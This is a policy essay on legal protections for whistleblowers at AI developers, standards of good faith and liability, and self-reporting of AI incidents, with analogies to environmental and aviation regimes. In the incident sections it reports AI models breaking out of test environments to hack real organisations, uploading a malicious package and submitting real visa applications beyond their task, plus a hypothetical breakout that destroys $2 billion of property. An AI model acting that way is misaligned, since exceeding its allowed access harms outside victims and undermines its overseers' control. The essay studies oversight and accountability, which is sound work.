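The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had the widest protections of the California proposals that reached the governor. It covered employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It would have let them tell the attorney general or the labour commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, also open to their contractors' staff. They would have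 had to send monthly updates to each person who used it, show the reports to uninvolved directors and officers every quarter, and keep the records for seven years.

In SB 53, the California Legislature kept the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors, but only for large developers. It dropped the seven-year rule and the coverage of contractors. It also limited the new protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

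Legislators made many of these cuts between September 2 and 5, 2025, according to the Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that companies feared for their trade secrets and worried that some people would abuse the protection if it covered a wide group. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. The Public Press misread the statute when it concluded that staff could report most problems only after someone had been hurt. The statute uses the definition of a critical safety incident to determine who is covered.

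Illinois's SB 315 copies most of California's wording but omits the clauses on legal fees and the burden of proof. It creates no private right to sue, so an employee who loses a job for reporting must rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the bill amends that act to ban retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. Since 2025, the general act has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal.

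SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but it refers to reports made under Section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the mistake, but an employee deciding whether to come forward may not want to rely on that.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. Workers there rely on the state's general labour law, which covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, usually after the worker has tried to raise the problem with a supervisor, and the danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. New York therefore protects more categories of worker and more kinds of warning than California does, but most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

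A federal law would cover staff in every state. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, no company could retaliate against current or former employees or contractors for reporting any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

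The bill would also void any agreement to give up these rights or to take a dispute to private arbitration first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee handling the bill to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

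The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers the widest range of people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of that act. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* cites these deadlines as a precedent for California. But the directive protects only reports of conduct that breaches EU law or defeats the purpose of EU rules, not reports of danger in general.

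### Three people who see the same danger

Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. The answer depends heavily on who gives the warning, as a variation on their example shows.

Suppose a developer plans to test a model's hacking skills in an environment that is poorly sealed off from the internet. The plan violates neither the law nor the company's published framework. A contractor hired to attack the model, an engineer who maintains the servers and a member of the safety team each notice the danger and report it to the attorney general. The developer fires all three.

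In California, the contractor would probably have no claim. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, neither SB 53 nor the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors, even though AI companies often use them for safety evaluations. A contractor who had worked full-time for one developer for years could argue in court that they were really an employee. The contractor would have a much better case in New York or under the federal bill.

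The engineer's position is less clear. Any employee in California can report a violation of the law, and SB 53 has made more conduct illegal. An engineer who knew that a developer had released a model without a promised safeguard, as critics alleged about GPT-5.3-Codex, could safely tell the attorney general. But the plan in this example is lawful, so the engineer would need to be a "covered employee" to be protected. LawAI explains that a broad reading of the term could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team. The engineer would have to report the plan without knowing which reading a court would choose.

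The safety team member is covered but must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. Few people could say with confidence whether a future test might cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A warning about malware built at criminals' direction, as in the $2 billion example, would fall outside the definition.

Even a protected warning might achieve nothing because, as LawAI points out, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law.

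| Law or bill | Contractor | Engineer outside the safety team | Report of a lawful but dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Protected if working on critical risks | Protected | Protected if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| California SB 53 and general law | Not protected | Protected for violations; otherwise unclear | Covered employees only, for catastrophic risks |
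| Illinois SB 315 and general law | Generally not protected | Protected | Protected for a substantial and specific danger |
| New York general law | Protected | Protected | Protected for a substantial and specific danger |
| Federal bill | Protected | Protected | Protected if the company failed to respond to the danger |
| EU directive | Protected for breaches | Protected for breaches | Generally not protected |

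Under the condition in the federal bill, an employee who contacts the government on the day a manager proposes the test might struggle to show that the company had already failed to respond. Raising the problem with a supervisor first would strengthen the case, but would also tell the company who was likely to report it.

### Proving retaliation and paying for it

Companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

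SB 53 makes it easier for employees to win disputes over whether they were dismissed for making a report. The employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. California's general law has a similar rule for reports of other violations. Neither rule would help an employee who objected to a lawful product over a less than catastrophic risk.

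Another gap is that employees may use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity through a leak, and have no claim under the act if the company punishes them.

The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. An employee's lawsuit is the greater threat. SB 53 lets courts award legal fees and issue temporary orders against the company, and requires them to consider whether retaliation would frighten other staff, but it does not mention compensation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses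 the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* expects further litigation over what employees can recover, while LawAI assumes that damages are available.

The federal bill is clearer because it provides for reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages. Yet an employee who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for a year would get $600,000 in back pay, less than a third of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Compensatory damages might cover the rest if a court agreed that the company had cancelled the shares in retaliation. SB 53 has no rule on cancelled equity, even though the threat of losing equity had kept many OpenAI employees quiet.

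### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

The case for using whistleblower protections to enforce safety protocols depends on whether employees reveal things that auditors and officials miss. The best-known evidence comes from a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*, in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

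Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became known, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities. Financial rewards seemed to make employees more willing to take that risk. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Billing records may also make health care fraud easier to prove, which could explain part of the difference. The study covers only frauds that came to light.

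Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government usually receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. A later study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2021, tested the effect of rewards more directly by using appeals court rulings that changed whistleblowers' financial incentives under the act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined or settled a larger share of the cases, which suggests that the extra claims were not mainly frivolous.

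Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers whistleblowers a reward, and a percentage of the current penalties would be worth little. Thirty per cent of California's $1 million maximum penalty is $300,000. Someone with Kokotajlo's shares would still lose money by reporting unless the state found several violations.

Reducing what employees lose by speaking up may work as well as paying them to do it. In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator when American states increased unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. These complaints are closer to the AI case than fraud reports are, because they concerned physical danger. But unemployment benefits would hardly matter to a researcher with $2 million in shares, so protecting equity would be the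 closer equivalent.

If employees were more willing to report, a developer could behave differently even if few of them ever did, because a higher chance of exposure can make taking real care a better option for the developer than faking it. However, employees can report only what they notice. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a better reporting channel would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had recognised the early signs.

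### How companies behave after a report

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal whistleblowing hotlines in a 2020 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, using records of well over a million reports from a company that runs hotlines for about a thousand American public companies. Over the next three years, a company one standard deviation above the average in hotline use had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements.

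The obvious explanation for why companies with more internal reports are sued less is that managers fixed problems before they reached a court. Well-run companies may also both encourage reports and get sued less, in which case requiring a badly run company to install a hotline would change little. In either case, a regulator would be wrong to treat a large number of internal reports as a sign of a dangerous company, since a developer that receives none may have made its staff afraid to report problems.

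External complaints also seem to improve companies' conduct. In a 2017 study in *The Accounting Review*, Jaron Wilde examined employees' complaints to the US labour department about retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. After such a complaint, companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax than similar companies without one. The improvement lasted at least two years. Some of it may have come from the scrutiny that follows any public dispute, or from a return to normal after an unusually bad period.

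Accounting is easier to study in this way than AI safety. Auditors check companies' accounts every year against detailed standards, so researchers can see whether reporting improved. No similar record exists of the care a developer takes before releasing a model. A developer might respond to a complaint by testing more thoroughly or by restricting which employees see the test results, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

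### Protection and false reports

Encode's worry that some employees would use the protections unfairly has some experimental support. In a 2020 paper in the *European Economic Review*, Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested it with a laboratory game. Participants played employers, who could break the rules; employees, who could report them truthfully or falsely; and prosecutors, who decided whether to investigate. Because protection made whistleblowers harder to dismiss, unproductive employees had a reason to invent a report.

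One study compared two standards for protecting whistleblowers. A belief-based standard could protect an employee who had no hard evidence, while a fact-based standard required evidence to support the report. Belief-based protection led to more truthful reports but also more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on employers. The fact-based standard reduced these problems.

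SB 53, New York's general law and the federal bill all use a form of the reasonable-belief standard. The experiment suggests that such a standard could overload an attorney general's office with weak claims. But the prosecutors in the game had few ways to tell good reports from bad ones, whereas a real investigator can ask for a test log or interview a colleague. Real employees must also have reasonable grounds for their reports, and inventing one can end a career in a small industry.

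A fact-based standard would suit some reports about AI better than others. If a developer skipped a test that its protocol required, the test log should show this, although the employee who knows may not have access to the log. But if an employee believes an unreleased model will help somebody cause a disaster, no proof can exist before the disaster. Requiring proof would exclude the lawful but dangerous plans that the signatories of the 2024 letter most wanted to report.

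California could have passed a narrower law without these difficulties, but it would have achieved less. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), written while the state was considering its options, observed that existing law already protected AI employees who reported legal violations. Another law protecting those employees would have been largely redundant unless it also covered reports of dangers to the public.

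### Reports from inside AI companies so far

California has not yet published any figures on reports made under SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The summary must be anonymized and aggregated, and the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. Illinois will publish a yearly report from 2029, but its act only requires it to cover safety incidents, not employees' reports.

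The first California figure will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that developers are careful, that their staff are afraid to report, or that few employees know about the law. It could also mean that employees used the internal channel or went to a federal agency, since the summary would not have to include those reports. A high number could come from one company with a serious problem or from several whose staff feel confident about reporting.

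Surveys of employees would help to distinguish these explanations, but most of the public evidence about staff views at AI companies is anecdotal. The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter were self-selected, so their complaints don't show how many colleagues agreed. The EU's code of practice offers a better measure. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so, but it does not require companies to publish the results.

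### A complaint channel that already reduces liability

American harassment law is the closest existing example of a reporting channel being used to reduce liability. In two 1998 sexual harassment cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court held that an employer is generally responsible when a supervisor creates a hostile workplace, but it also created a defence. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. Employers usually rely on a complaint procedure to prove both.

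An employer cannot use the defence if the harassment led to a concrete action such as dismissal or demotion. The employer also has to do more than write a policy. Boca Raton lost because it never gave its policy to the beach lifeguards, including Beth Ann Faragher.

Most harassment victims don't complain, although the rule assumes that a reasonable victim will. A task force of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, reviewed the research in 2016. It found that about three in four people who experienced harassment at work never raised it with a supervisor, manager or union representative. Many feared that nobody would believe them or that they would suffer for complaining. An employer can therefore benefit from the fear that its complaint procedure is supposed to overcome, unless a court accepts that the fear was reasonable.

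In a 2019 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev tested whether harassment grievance procedures worked, using data on 805 American companies over 32 years. Companies' own harassment figures are unreliable, so the researchers tracked women's representation in management instead, because women who suffer harassment often quit. That representation tended to fall after companies introduced a grievance procedure and to rise after they trained managers to notice signs of harassment and intervene.

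The measure is indirect, and most of the period studied came before the 1998 rulings, so the study can't show the defence's effect. But it suggests that the Supreme Court rewarded a procedure that often failed to help the people it was meant for. An AI developer's hotline could fail in the same way if employees who used it got no useful response and then left.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, and colleagues analysed more than a thousand federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 in a 2011 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*. They found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of a policy or grievance procedure as evidence that the employer had complied with the law, without asking whether it worked. Edelman argues that employers respond to a vague law by creating visible structures such as these, and that once most employers have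 them, judges come to see them as what the law requires.

The same thing could happen quickly in AI. SB 53 already requires every large developer to run an anonymous reporting channel. If a later law reduced liability for companies with a reasonable channel, and courts judged reasonableness by what rivals did, every large developer could qualify for the reduction on the day the law took effect.

### Adapting the defence to AI

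The half of the harassment defence that concerns the employee's failure to complain would make no sense for an AI disaster. In a harassment case, the employee who fails to complain is the one who loses compensation. If a model destroyed $2 billion of property, the owners would never have had access to the developer's hotline, and it would be unfair to deny them compensation because the developer's employees had kept quiet.

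A legislature could still reward good treatment of whistleblowers by reducing state penalties or limiting punitive damages, without affecting compensation for victims. To avoid the problem Edelman identified, a court would have to examine what happened to the people who used a reporting channel, not just whether the channel existed. It could check how many still worked for the company a year later, how quickly managers replied, and whether any report had changed a decision. The monthly updates and quarterly reports under SB 53 should create some of this evidence. They would also make it harder for directors to claim after a disaster that nobody had warned them.

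Because a channel receives only a few reports a year, judging it by these results could mean that one resignation decides whether the developer qualifies. Managers might then discourage difficult employees from using the channel. A law could instead leave the judgement to the court, as the US sentencing guidelines do for compliance programmes.

A simpler option is to remove liability protection from companies that retaliate, much as the harassment defence fails when a supervisor dismisses the victim. Suppose a developer would lose a liability shield like the one in SB 3444 if it punished an employee for a safety report. Dismissing a whistleblower could then expose the company to a $2 billion claim if the reported danger came about, a much stronger deterrent than a $10,000 penalty. The court would only have to decide whether the company had retaliated, rather than assess the quality of its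 entire reporting system.

The developer might respond by offering a departing employee a generous settlement in return for silence, and then no lawsuit would reveal the retaliation. The condition would therefore have to cover exit agreements as well as dismissals. A company would lose its liability protection if it had made an employee's shares depend on not reporting a danger.

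## Good faith and self-reported incidents

When an employee warns a developer's managers of a danger, the managers must decide what to say publicly, what to do about the danger and whether to tell the authorities. "Good faith" means something different for each decision. A company makes a false statement in good faith if it honestly and reasonably believes the statement is true. In disputes over harm, good faith usually means that the company neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk. After an incident, it means reporting what happened, fixing the problem and cooperating with investigators.

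A developer can act in good faith at one stage and not at another. It might release a model recklessly but report the resulting disaster within an hour, or take great care before the release but hide a later incident. A law that rewards "good faith" without defining it leaves courts to decide which of these developers deserves leniency.

### False statements that a developer believed

In California's SB 53, "good faith" means honest belief. The act bans a false statement about catastrophic risk unless the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so honest belief is not enough by itself. The same rule applies to large developers' statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Only large developers face a civil penalty for a false statement of either kind.

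In the earlier example, a developer wrongly announced that its model could give attackers no meaningful help. The exemption would probably apply if experts had spent weeks trying to get such help from the model. If the developer had relied on one outdated test, its belief would be honest but unreasonable, and the announcement would violate the act. The act doesn't specify whose belief counts when a tester knows a claim is false but the person writing the announcement does not. The reasonableness condition should settle most of these cases, because a developer that publishes safety claims without asking its testers has not behaved reasonably.

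The exemption covers only a developer's statements. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could cite its reading of an ambiguous framework to defend its statement that it had complied. But if a court decided that the framework required the missing safeguards, releasing the model without them would still be a violation, because SB 53 has no good-faith exception for breaking a framework. At most, an honest mistake might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

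The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on outside verification, copies California's exemption but attaches it to a narrower ban. The ban covers only inaccurate statements or false impressions that a developer "knowingly" puts in the transparency report accompanying a new model. An honest but careless developer would not break this ban anyway, so the exemption adds little.

| What the developer believed | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, in a transparency report |
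|---|---|---|
| The statement was true, after reasonable checks | Exempt | No violation |
| The statement was true, without reasonable checks | Violation | Probably no violation |
| The statement was false | Violation | Violation |

California's wording therefore gives developers a reason to check their claims before publishing them, whereas a developer that checks under the federal wording may discover the fact that makes its statement unlawful.

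### A warning before release

When a model causes harm, what the developer knew beforehand can determine how much it owes. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines three levels of fault in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many courts follow:

- **Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care, even if the defendant never noticed the danger.
- **Recklessness** requires the defendant to know of the risk, or to know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position. The defendant must also have skipped a precaution so cheap, compared with the danger, that skipping it showed indifference.
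- **Intent** means acting in order to cause the harm, or knowing that it is substantially certain to follow.

Suppose an AI agent twice breaks out of a simulated network during tests. The safety team writes a memo, managers meet to discuss it, and the company releases the model a week later. A customer's agent then breaks into several companies' networks on its own and destroys $2 billion of property. The developer released the model despite a warning, but how much it is at fault depends on what happened in the week before release.

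If engineers traced the breakouts to a fault in the model, corrected it and repeated the tests many times without another breakout, the developer may not have been negligent, because it made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong. If the managers assumed that the company's untested monitoring would catch a rogue agent, a jury could easily find negligence. Recklessness would be harder to prove because the managers believed they had dealt with the problem. But if they accepted that breakouts would probably continue, and rejected a cheap fix because a rival was about to release its own model, the victims would have a strong case for recklessness.

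The cost of the fix matters as well as the managers' knowledge. In the earlier example, $10 million of care would have prevented $20 million of expected harm. Skipping it looks negligent, but the precaution would have been a substantial expense, equal to half the expected harm. If the fix had cost only $200,000, a hundredth of the expected harm, knowingly refusing to pay for it would look much more like indifference.

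None of these versions involves intent. A developer with a billion users may be almost certain that its model will contribute to harm somewhere, but under the Restatement's commentary, the "substantially certain" rule covers only harm to a particular person or a small group.

A liability shield like SB 3444's excludes only intentional and reckless harm. Under it, the developer with untested monitoring would owe nothing, while the one that rejected the cheap fix could owe the full $2 billion. The memo and the meeting minutes would be the main evidence in either case.

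### Good-faith compliance and punitive damages

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999). Carole Kolstad sued the association, her employer, after it promoted a man instead of her. A jury found that it had discriminated and awarded her $52,718 in back pay, but the trial judge did not let the jury consider punitive damages.

Federal law allows punitive damages against an employer that discriminates with malice or reckless indifference to a worker's rights. The Supreme Court held that meeting this standard depends on whether the employer knew it might be breaking federal law. Under that test alone, teaching managers about discrimination law would make a company easier to punish, because the managers could no longer plead ignorance. To avoid discouraging such training, the Court ruled five to four that an employer does not owe punitive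 damages when a manager's decision went against the employer's good-faith efforts to comply with the law. The employer must still compensate the worker.

The same dilemma applies to an AI developer's safety tests. A rule like Kolstad's would protect a developer if a product manager secretly switched off a safeguard that the company took seriously, but it would offer little protection if the chief executive had read a safety warning and approved the release. In *Passantino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2000), a federal appeals court refused to apply the defence to wrongdoing by executives senior enough to be treated as the company itself. Another appeals court, in *Lowery v. Circuit City* (2000), upheld punitive damages against an employer that had a written policy and training, because the jury could doubt that the company was sincere about them.

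Kolstad interprets a federal employment statute, so state courts don't have to follow it in negligence cases against AI developers. It is still a useful model for legislators because it limits punitive damages without reducing victims' compensation for their losses.

### Disclosures before any offer of leniency

Good faith is easier to observe after an incident, and several developers had the chance to show it in 2026. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, other developers searched their own records. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that these developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

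In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four such incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

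*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another kind of error, which Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic told the department on October 8, about five months after the first application. Whether that was prompt depends on when the company discovered the problem.

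These disclosures show that some developers will report incidents without a promise of leniency, but not that developers report most incidents. Each disclosed incident involved an outside organisation that might have noticed the intrusion itself, so staying silent was risky. The attack on Hugging Face had also made rogue agents a public issue, and a company that found an old incident could present it as part of an industry-wide problem. By October, when it filed for a stock market listing, Anthropic had another reason to be candid, because companies selling shares to the public must disclose important risks.

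GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the hacked companies, as well as from AI developers. When an incident stays inside a developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to reveal it. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what, when and how to report.

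### What the White House asked for

The visa applications prompted a response from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force that President Trump had recently announced. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force told AI companies they must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. The force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

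Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's leaders also said "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the force put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system. According to the White House, attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for companies on handling incidents.

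金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an anonymous official's account of a closed meeting on November 12. According to the official, members of the force told federal agencies that the agencies' usual grounds for acting against companies over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information. The members urged the agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months.

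Accounts differ on who would benefit. The Chinese report describes the proposal as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, describes it as relief for companies that voluntarily and in good faith report AI-driven attacks affecting them. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) similarly mentions banks, energy companies and emergency services. The difference matters because a bank that reports an attack is usually its victim, whereas a developer may be reporting harm that its own model caused.

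The White House put part of the proposal in writing in a memo of December 7. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that it told agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" and take lawful steps to encourage voluntary reporting. Agencies have 12 months to do this. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, adds that companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported. According to 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, the memo applies to individuals and companies that find a vulnerability or incident and report it to help with recovery or prevention. A developer that reports an attack by its own model might fit that description, but this will depend on the agencies' new policies.

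### Whom the measures bind

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Addressed to | Legal force | Victims' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 9 | Demand to report and remedy incidents | AI companies | No stated penalty | Unaffected |
| November 12 | Advice to limit regulatory liability | Federal agencies | Recommendation | Unaffected |
| December 7 | Memo on voluntary reporting | Federal agencies | Instruction to review policies and act within existing law | Unaffected |

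None of these measures gives a developer a defence in court against claims by people its model harmed. A federal agency can waive its own penalties, but neither it nor the White House can cancel a negligence claim under state law by issuing a memo. State attorneys general can still sue, as California's did in November over the Hugging Face attack.

Congress can go further, but it has done so only narrowly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat data with the government, but not from claims over the breach itself. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that a coalition of 35 industry groups was pressing Congress to renew the act. Stan writes that the act's protections lapsed in January, but DiMolfetta and 정 both describe an extension into December.

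The October demand is also hard to reconcile with the later offer. Leniency is valuable only to a company that expects a penalty, and the force had not named one. It is also unclear which reports would count as voluntary if reporting is compulsory. The December memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, which would include most incidents in 2026. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition and require a report within 72 hours. Under such a law, most of the voluntary reports that the White House wants to reward would become compulsory.

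### How the EPA rewards self-reporting

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered clearer terms since 1995 under its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. The EPA usually divides a civil penalty into two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions avoids the whole of the first part. In summary, it must have:

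- found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system
- found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required
- told the EPA in writing within 21 days
- done so before the government or an outside complainant would probably have identified the violation
- corrected it, normally within 60 days, and taken steps to prevent another
- not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the previous three years
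- cooperated with the agency

The policy also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, may have created an imminent and substantial danger, or broke an existing order or agreement. A company that meets every condition except the one about audits and management systems gets a 75% reduction instead.

Suppose the full penalty is $140,000, of which $100,000 reflects the seriousness of the violation and $40,000 is what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that qualifies fully pays $40,000, and one that found the violation by chance pays $65,000. The EPA can still recover the savings, so a company cannot profit by breaking the law and then confessing. The policy does not reduce what the company owes to anyone it harmed.

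If California's account of the Hugging Face attack is right, OpenAI would not have qualified for a similar policy, because the victim discovered the attack first. Anthropic would have had a better case over the visa applications if it found them through its own review and reported them within 21 days. A developer whose model had destroyed $2 billion of property would not benefit from such a policy, however quickly it reported the incident.

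### What the environmental studies found

The Audit Policy has produced many disclosures, but mostly of minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (*Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, 2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found through its normal enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically less serious and more often concerned paperwork, such as a missing report, than pollution.

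This could mean that companies report small problems and hide large ones. It could also mean that companies willing to audit themselves have few large problems, or that inspectors concentrate on serious ones. Comparing two sets of known violations cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody can count the violations that companies found and kept secret.

The threat of inspection seems to explain much of the reporting. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Sarah Stafford found in a 2007 article in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* that facilities handling hazardous waste were more likely to disclose violations if regulators inspected them often. Both results match the theory that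 leniency encourages reporting only when facilities that stay silent risk being caught.

Stafford also found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and that those with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. A facility could therefore disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a serious one. Toffel and Short, writing in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2011, also found that regulators scrutinised self-reporting facilities less. But those facilities went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, which suggests that they deserved the lighter treatment.

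The two sets of findings are compatible. Most facilities may report honestly while some exploit the policy, and a company that discloses only a missing form may still be improving in other ways. But in all of these studies companies chose whether to report, so disclosure could predict improvement without causing it. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might both disclose old violations and clean up the site. Comparing facilities of similar size, industry and record reduces this problem, but such data rarely show a change in managers' attitudes.

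The result about inspections is the most worrying one for AI. No official routinely inspects frontier developers, so a developer with a secret incident has much less reason to confess than a frequently inspected waste facility does. If regulators rewarded developers that report early by scrutinising them less, as the EPA did, they could also lose track of the few companies they know anything about.

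### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon after so that pilots, controllers and others could share such near misses.

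The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because the FAA found that people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its public database. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or licence suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

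NASA has received more than two million reports and used them to issue safety alerts about problems such as confusing charts and faulty equipment. This shows that people will report their own mistakes when reporting is safe, but it is unclear how many accidents the system has prevented, because better aircraft, better training and many other changes also made flying much safer over the same period. NASA warns that its database cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots have heard of the system.

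Pilots also have unusually strong reasons to report. They share the danger with their passengers, and filing a report has few downsides for them. A company that reports itself has to consider lawsuits, its share price and its rivals. The FAA's separate disclosure programme for companies is therefore a closer comparison for AI developers, and it has a mixed record.

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed to the FAA that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but the airline kept flying the planes for days before inspecting them and finding cracks in several. Two FAA inspectors described the episode to Congress in 2008, and the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, which Southwest later settled for $7.5 million. The disclosure was accurate, but the FAA had rewarded it without checking that the airline had stopped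 flying uninspected planes.
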